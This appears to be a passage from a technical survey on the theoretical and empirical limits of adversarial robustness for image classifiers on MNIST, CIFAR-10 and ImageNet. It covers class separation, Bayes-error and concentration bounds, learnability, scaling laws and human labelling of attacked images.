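At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, the matching limits are zero. Bhagoji and colleagues found a bound of zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at almost every budget up to 0.5. At 0.5 the bound jumps to 50%, because an adversary can then turn any image into uniform mid-grey. For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, Pydi and Jog's bound was still zero at 40/255, five times the usual budget. If that bound is exact, every cat in the sample differs from every dog by more than 80 brightness steps in at least one pixel value.

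Two images are far apart in ℓ∞ if even one pixel differs greatly, and photographs of different things nearly always have such a pixel. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) confirmed this separation on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. For each training and test image, the researchers measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, no image was close enough to a differently labelled training image for their allowed perturbations to overlap at the usual budgets.

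They argue from this that accuracy and robustness should be compatible on these datasets. If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest possible image. An image altered by at most ε is still more than ε from every image of another class, so the classifier labels it correctly. The researchers use a smoother version of this classifier, a function whose output changes only gradually around each image. They attribute the shortfall of real classifiers to training methods.

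The measurements support this for the images in the datasets, but they are weaker evidence about all the images that could have been in them. The two Gaussian classes above would pass the same test, both within the training sample and between the training and test samples, even though an adversary with a budget of 0.03 defeats every classifier for them.

Even if the classes are separated, learning the classifier may be hard, because the nearest-image rule needs every possible image and a real classifier has only a sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to some image of another class than to any other image of its own class. A nearest-neighbour classifier then misclassifies it even without an attack.

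The distance between classes is also a poor guide to the best training budget. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) compares the budget suggested by the minimum distance between classes with other training budgets. The best overall accuracy came at about twice the suggested budget on two-dimensional data and at less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

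### Limits from the Bayes error

A different method estimates the density of each class and calculates the overlap from that. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could have on unperturbed inputs, and it is positive when the same image could belong to more than one class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, by Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun, extends this idea to classifiers that must be robust. The calculation goes as follows:

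1. Estimate the density of each class by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every sampled image and adds the bumps up.
2. Convolve each density with the perturbation set. This spreads the probability at each image evenly over all the images within ε of it, as if someone had added random noise within the budget.
3. Give each point the label of the class with the highest convolved density there.
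4. Count as lost all the convolved probability close enough to a boundary that points with different labels lie within ε. Everywhere else, count the probability that belongs to a class other than the most likely one.

One minus the total is the limit on certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a mathematical proof guarantees the right answer within the budget.

Convolution can only increase the Bayes error. A classifier can choose the best label for each image separately before convolution, but afterwards images that needed different labels may be mixed at the same point. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on one artificial two-dimensional dataset and from 5.39% to 9.66% on another.

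For CIFAR-10, the limit is 67.49% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The best certified accuracy at that budget rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so if this limit is correct, about five points of improvement remain. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes errors of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 3.1% to 5.2%, so most of the 32.5% unavoidable error on CIFAR-10 comes from requiring robustness.

The measured distances between classes suggest almost no overlap at this budget. Zhang and Sun answer that photography and compression lose information, so some images can't be labelled with certainty, and that people in CIFAR-10H disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images. But about 51 people labelled each image, so a single misclick counts as disagreement, and most images have low label uncertainty. Such ambiguity can explain a Bayes error of a few per cent, but not a loss of 32.5%.

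Zhang and Sun (2024) weaken the requirement in a companion paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, by counting an image as robust if at most a share κ of its neighbourhood gets a different label. They prove that the limit rises with κ. The best classifier under this rule is also completely robust within a smaller neighbourhood of each image that passes. The weaker requirement suits random disturbances better than an adversary, who needs to find only one point that gets a different label.

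### A classifier above the limit

The 67.49% limit is supposed to hold for any classifier at 2/255, but the CIFAR-10 classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked had 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its robust accuracy at 2/255 can't be lower, because every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255.

That accuracy was measured with attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, and is not proven. But the limit is meant to apply to every classifier's actual robustness, whether or not anyone can certify it. This classifier's actual robust accuracy would be below 67.49% only if more than 600 of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial example within 2/255 that a search with four times the budget missed. The limit is much more likely to be too low.

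The density estimate is one likely cause. In 3,072 dimensions, even 50,000 images are very sparse, so the estimated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Narrow bumps around well-separated images don't overlap, while bumps that are too wide create overlap between classes that the photographs don't have.

The formula itself also overstates the error, because it applies the perturbation twice. Step 2 moves each image by up to ε, and step 4 lets the adversary move it by up to another ε. Suppose two classes contain one image each, 2.1ε apart on a line. A boundary halfway between the images classifies both robustly. After step 2, each image has become a band of width 2ε, with a gap of 0.1ε between the bands. Step 4 counts every point within ε of the other band as an error, which is 45% of each band. The formula therefore limits robust accuracy to 55%, although the halfway boundary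 achieves 100%.

Without the boundary strip in step 4, the calculation gives only the Bayes error of the convolved distribution. If the densities are right, this is a valid lower bound on adversarial error, because the adversary can choose to add random noise. In the two-image example, the bound is zero, which is the correct answer.

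## How far trained classifiers fall short on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, overlap between classes can't explain why trained classifiers fail under attack. The other possible explanation is concentration, which Mahloujifar and colleagues tested in 2019 using the published error rates of three robust classifiers. For each classifier, they searched for an error region at least as large as its clean error, then compared the region's size after expansion by the attack budget with the classifier's adversarial risk.

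Two of the classifiers came from Madry and colleagues, whose 2018 work made PGD training the standard defence. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, their classifier had a clean error of 1.20% and an adversarial risk of 10.70%. The rectangle search found a region that grew from 1.35% of the test images to 8.28%. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, their classifier had a clean error of 12.70% and an adversarial risk of 52.96%, while the best region grew from 14.22% to 29.21%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the MNIST classifier was close to the intrinsic limit, but that concentration could not explain the 24-point gap between adversarial risk and the size of the enlarged region on CIFAR-10.

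The conclusion about CIFAR-10 was sound, but the one about MNIST didn't follow. A search gives only an upper bound on the lowest possible adversarial risk, so a classifier whose risk is just above that bound may still be far from that minimum if the search missed better regions.

Their own ℓ2 result for MNIST suggested that some regions had been missed. At a budget of 1.5, a classifier from Schott and colleagues had a clean error of 1.00% and an adversarial risk of 20.00%. At the same budget, a union of 20 balls grew from 1.08% to only 2.12%.

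Prescott and colleagues searched over half-spaces and found one that grew from 1.25% of the test images to 1.75% when expanded by an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Before expansion, it held slightly more images than Madry and colleagues' classifier got wrong, so the comparison is fair. The classifier's adversarial risk is 10.7%, so the gap on MNIST is about 9 points instead of 2.4, and concentration accounts for at most about half a point of that risk.

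### Matching the clean error

For CIFAR-10, Prescott and colleagues' main results are for α = 5%, which is too low for a fair comparison with Madry and colleagues' classifier. That classifier errs on 12.7% of unaltered images, so it can't be robust on more than 87.3% and can't reach the half-space limit of 93.7%. Comparing it with that limit would count ordinary mistakes as a lack of robustness. An α above 12.7% wouldn't work either, because the resulting limit doesn't apply to a classifier that accurate.

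We can roughly adjust the half-space limit to other error rates. If the weighted sums of pixel values follow a normal distribution, growth from 5.22% to 6.28% means that the boundary moved by 0.092 standard deviations. The same half-space direction at another threshold α then grows to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + 0.092).

At α = 8%, the formula gives a limit of 90.5%, which agrees with the roughly 90% that Zhang and Evans report for concentration without labels. The limits marked "extrapolated" in the table come from this formula.

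| Data and budget | Year of classifier | Clean error | Robust accuracy | Limit from half-spaces or balls | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 2018 | 1.2% | 89.3% | 98.3% | 91.7% (rectangles) |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 2019 | 1.0% | 80.0% | 97.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2018 | 12.7% | 47.0% | 85.3% (extrapolated) | 70.8% (rectangles) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2019 | 10.3% | 59.5% | 88.0% (extrapolated) | – |
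| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2021 | about 8% | 66% | about 90% | 82% (with label condition) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2024 | 6.3% | 73.7% | 92.5% (extrapolated) | – |
| ImageNet10, generated, ℓ2 2 | 2020 | 16.6% | 49.1% | – | at most 84.6% (generator) |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the classifier and the half-space limit fell from 38 points in 2018 to 19 in 2024. The true 2024 gap can't be much larger, because even without any expansion the limit for that year's classifier would be only 93.7%.

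Bartoldson and colleagues trained the 2024 classifier on 500 million images. It set a CIFAR-10 record by classifying 73.7% of the test images correctly under attack, up from 71.07%. Of the 26.3% it gets wrong, clean errors account for 6.3 points and concentration for at most about 1.2, which leaves almost 19 points unexplained. Any later record narrows this gap by roughly the number of points it adds.

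The robust accuracies in the table also depend on the attack used to measure them. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a PGD attack usually gives a robust accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. They measured their record accuracy with AutoAttack, while the 2018 figures come from older attacks, so the early gaps were probably larger than the table shows.

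The ImageNet10 limit in the last row is only an upper bound, so the 35-point difference doesn't show that a much better classifier exists.

### Why the robust classifier may be impossible to learn

A half-space limit shows that a robust classifier exists, but it doesn't measure how hard that classifier would be to learn.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed problems in which a robust classifier exists but nobody could learn it from a realistic amount of data. For any number n of training examples, they set the number of input coordinates d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. Each input is built as follows:

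1. The first d − 1 coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, so they pick out one corner of a cube.
2. A rule φ assigns +1 or −1 to every corner. This is the label.
3. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

An ordinary classifier can label every input correctly from the sign of the last coordinate. This doesn't work against an adversary, who can set that coordinate to zero with a perturbation of size δ. A robust classifier has to use the corner instead. Given φ, it could round the first d − 1 coordinates to +1 or −1 and be robust to any perturbation smaller than 1.

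But φ can be any rule, so the labels of the corners in the training set give no information about the labels of the others. With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, d is 23 and the cube has about 4.2 million corners. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and on the rest the learner can only guess once the adversary has erased the last coordinate. Any learning algorithm therefore has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over all possible rules.

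These problems have no concentration. Any two inputs at different corners differ by 2 in at least one coordinate, so expanding a set of inputs by less than 2 adds no new inputs. The concentration function h(α, ε) is then α (when some set of corners has exactly that probability), and intrinsic robustness is 1 − α, the highest possible value. A search that reported this value would be correct, even though learning a robust classifier would be hopeless. So the near-perfect half-space limits for CIFAR-10 are compatible with both an easy learning problem and an impossible one.

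Prach and Lampert also prove that a number of examples exponential in the input dimension d is enough if the inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1 and some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size δ. With 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against perturbations of size up to δ/2.

This follows from dividing the cube into cells with sides of at most δ. With that many examples, less than 1% of the probability is expected to lie in cells without a training example. A test image in any other cell has a training example of its own class within δ, while examples of other classes are at least 2δ away. A perturbation of δ/2 can't bring the image closer to an example of another class than to one of its own.

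For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, δ is 16/255 and the formula requires more than 10^3,700 images. The guarantee covers every possible distribution, so it doesn't show how many photographs would be enough in practice.

### How robust accuracy grows with data

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of the amount of training data on real images by training classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10. When they halved the number of images, they doubled the number of passes through them, so every classifier received the same amount of computation. They used networks whose outputs can't change by more than their inputs do, which makes it easy to prove that a prediction is robust.

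At an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or 0.14, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, fell on different parts of the same S-shaped curve. Accuracy starts near chance, rises steadily with each doubling, and flattens near 100%. Extra computation on the same images helped much less.

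One network reached 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. If each doubling of the training set kept adding five percentage points, reaching 90% would take five to six more doublings, or about 2.5 million images in total. The gains shrink before then, so the real number would be higher, but still far below the exponential worst case.

The networks are large enough to fit the existing data. After 3,000 passes through the training set without random alteration of the images, one network had almost perfect certified accuracy on that set even at a budget of 1, about seven times the usual budget. Its accuracy on test images was far lower. Dai and colleagues' failure to fit a small training set with TRADES therefore reflects the budget or the training method, and doesn't show that neural networks in general can't fit images robustly.

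Prach and Lampert also built one architecture that reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on the loss function. The special design of certified networks therefore doesn't prevent them from generalising to new images, though they generalise much less well when trained for robustness than when trained for accuracy.

### Features too small to survive an attack

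In the cube problem, the easiest clue to the label is also the smallest. Prach and Lampert looked for similar clues in CIFAR-10 by training classifiers on only some of the images' principal components.

| Components kept, of 3,072 | Share of variance | Ordinary test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The highest-variance components contain surprisingly little information that generalises to new images, although a network could fit the training labels almost perfectly from the first 16. Most of the information an ordinary classifier needs is in the low-variance components.

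An adversary can easily overwrite those components. If each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25, the components after the first 512 contribute about nine brightness steps per value, and the last 1,024 contribute less than one. An ℓ∞ adversary with the usual budget can change every value by up to eight steps.

Prach and Lampert then removed only components 17 to 512, keeping the first 16 and everything after the 512th. An ordinary classifier reached 86% on these images, but a robust one reached only 35%. The images still contained large features that generalise badly and small ones that generalise well, as in the cube problem.

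This helps explain how CIFAR-10 can have slow-growing error regions when trained classifiers have fast-growing ones. The half-space search finds directions in which the images vary a lot compared with the changes an adversary can make. A network trained for accuracy relies heavily on directions in which the images vary little, so a small perturbation can move many of them across its decision boundary. Adversarial training discourages this reliance, but the network then has to use features that take more examples to learn.

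### Computation and the scaling law

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues argued in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2019) that finding a robust classifier may take too much computation even with enough examples. They constructed a problem in which a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier, but no algorithm from a broad class can find it in a reasonable time. Prach and Lampert note that many such constructions, like their own, combine a rule that is hard to learn with a small extra feature that reveals the label.

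These constructions show that computation can be the obstacle. To find out how much it matters for CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on training sets of between 5 million and 100 million images. Since CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, they generated the rest with diffusion models and similar generators. They attacked every training image in ten steps, which made each step of training take about nine times as much computation as usual.

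They fitted the results with a formula for the loss on test images:

L = A/N^p + B/D^q + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, p and q are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is what remains with unlimited amounts of both. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the generated images match real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues checked the formula on images from two generators that they had left out of the fit, and it predicted those losses accurately.

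The formula showed that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third the size, trained on more images, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%.

It predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. Training the record-setting network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

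If the prediction is right, the limited size of networks and datasets accounts for about 16 of the 19 points between the 2024 classifier and the half-space limit. Scaling up would close that much of the gap, but with current methods nobody could afford the compute.

The prediction extends the fitted curve across more than eight orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents would greatly change the required computation. It also applies only to one family of networks trained in one way. A method that used data more efficiently would have different constants and might have a different plateau. The 90% figure is therefore weaker evidence of what is possible than the half-space limit, which applies to real CIFAR-10 images and doesn't depend on any training method.

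### Labels that change under attack

Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the plateau to invalid images, meaning attacked images that people no longer recognise as the original class. Grading these images by their original labels makes a perfect score impossible. They estimate that humans are about 90% accurate on the attacked test set, which is very close to the predicted plateau.

The match may be partly a coincidence, because the human estimate depends on which network the attack targeted. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that people are more easily fooled by images made to attack a robust network than by images made to attack an ordinary one. Attacks on a stronger classifier could therefore fool more people and lower the human score. GPT-4, the fourth rater, correctly labelled 44% of the images that had fooled the network, for an estimated accuracy of 85.3%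 on the full test set, though newer models might do better.

Changed labels can explain only part of the gap. Even if we counted all the invalid images as successes for the classifier, its robust accuracy would rise only to 81.0%, still 11.5 points below the half-space limit. That figure may be too high, because a different perturbation of the same photograph might fool the network without obscuring the label. Once Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, estimated human accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 79.5% for the classifier.

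Prach and Lampert take human vision as proof that accurate and robust classifiers exist. This is reasonable at their Euclidean budget of 0.14, which is about a twelfth of the length that an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can reach. Few labels are likely to change at such small budgets, so data and scale must explain the shortfall there.

### Larger images and ImageNet

As recently as 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues concluded that high dimension is a basic cause of adversarial examples. They trained 192 networks on three image collections at four resolutions. The networks had to classify vegetable seeds, classify food, or identify which of ten image generators had made a picture. The researchers measured how large a perturbation had to be to fool each network on 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions,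 with the typical change per pixel value in brightness steps.

| Images | 64 × 64, change per value | 400 × 400, change per value | 64 × 64, ℓ2 length | 400 × 400, ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 2.1 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per pixel value fell sharply as resolution rose, but the total Euclidean length of the perturbation increased, so whether larger images are easier to attack depends on the measure. Change per value is closer to what a person would notice, and by that measure larger images are clearly easier to attack across all three datasets.

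Concentration theorems don't explain the trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected an exponent in the published theorem for images spread over a cube, from −2πε² to −πε², and then put their estimates of class volume into it. For the seeds at 64 × 64 pixels, the corrected bound becomes informative only when the adversary can change a typical value by about 76% of the full brightness range, while the attacks needed less than 3%.

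Higher resolution can't by itself make robust classification harder by this measure. A classifier for 256 × 256 images can average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to a classifier for 64 × 64 images. Averaging can't increase the typical change per value, because changes within a block partly cancel out or, at most, stay the same size. The combined classifier is therefore at least as hard to fool as the 64 × 64 one. Yet for the food images, a change of only 2.4 steps was enough to fool the most robust 256 × 256 network, compared with 4.5 for the best 64 × 64 network.

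The small images in the experiment were shrunk by a slightly different method, so the construction might not reach exactly 4.5 steps. It still suggests that the extra vulnerability comes from how networks use the added detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks, but this argument supports the second explanation.

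The same reasoning applies to error regions. For any region of small images, the large images that shrink into it form a region with the same probability. If an adversary can change each value in a large image by at most ε, the block averages also change by at most ε, so the large-image region grows no faster than the small-image one. At a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the concentration function of large photographs therefore can't exceed that of their block-averaged versions.

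No published estimate of concentration covers ImageNet's full-size photographs. The closest result is an upper limit on robustness for ImageNet10's generated 32 × 32 pictures. That limit doesn't carry over to larger images, which give a classifier more information.

The usual ImageNet crop is 224 × 224 pixels, so averaging 7 × 7 blocks gives 32 × 32 images, the same size as those in CIFAR-10. Researchers could run the half-space search on these small images and apply the resulting estimate to the full-size photographs at the same ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 budget on the full-size photographs corresponds to one seventh of that budget on the small images.

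Until someone does this, published robust accuracies for ImageNet, usually reported at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, can't be compared with a measured concentration limit. Average brightness gives a rough idea of the limit, since it amounts to shrinking each photograph to a single value. If average brightness follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12, expanding the set of the brightest 20% of photographs by 4/255 increases its share to about 24%. A classifier with 20% clean error could then have a robust accuracy of about 76%.
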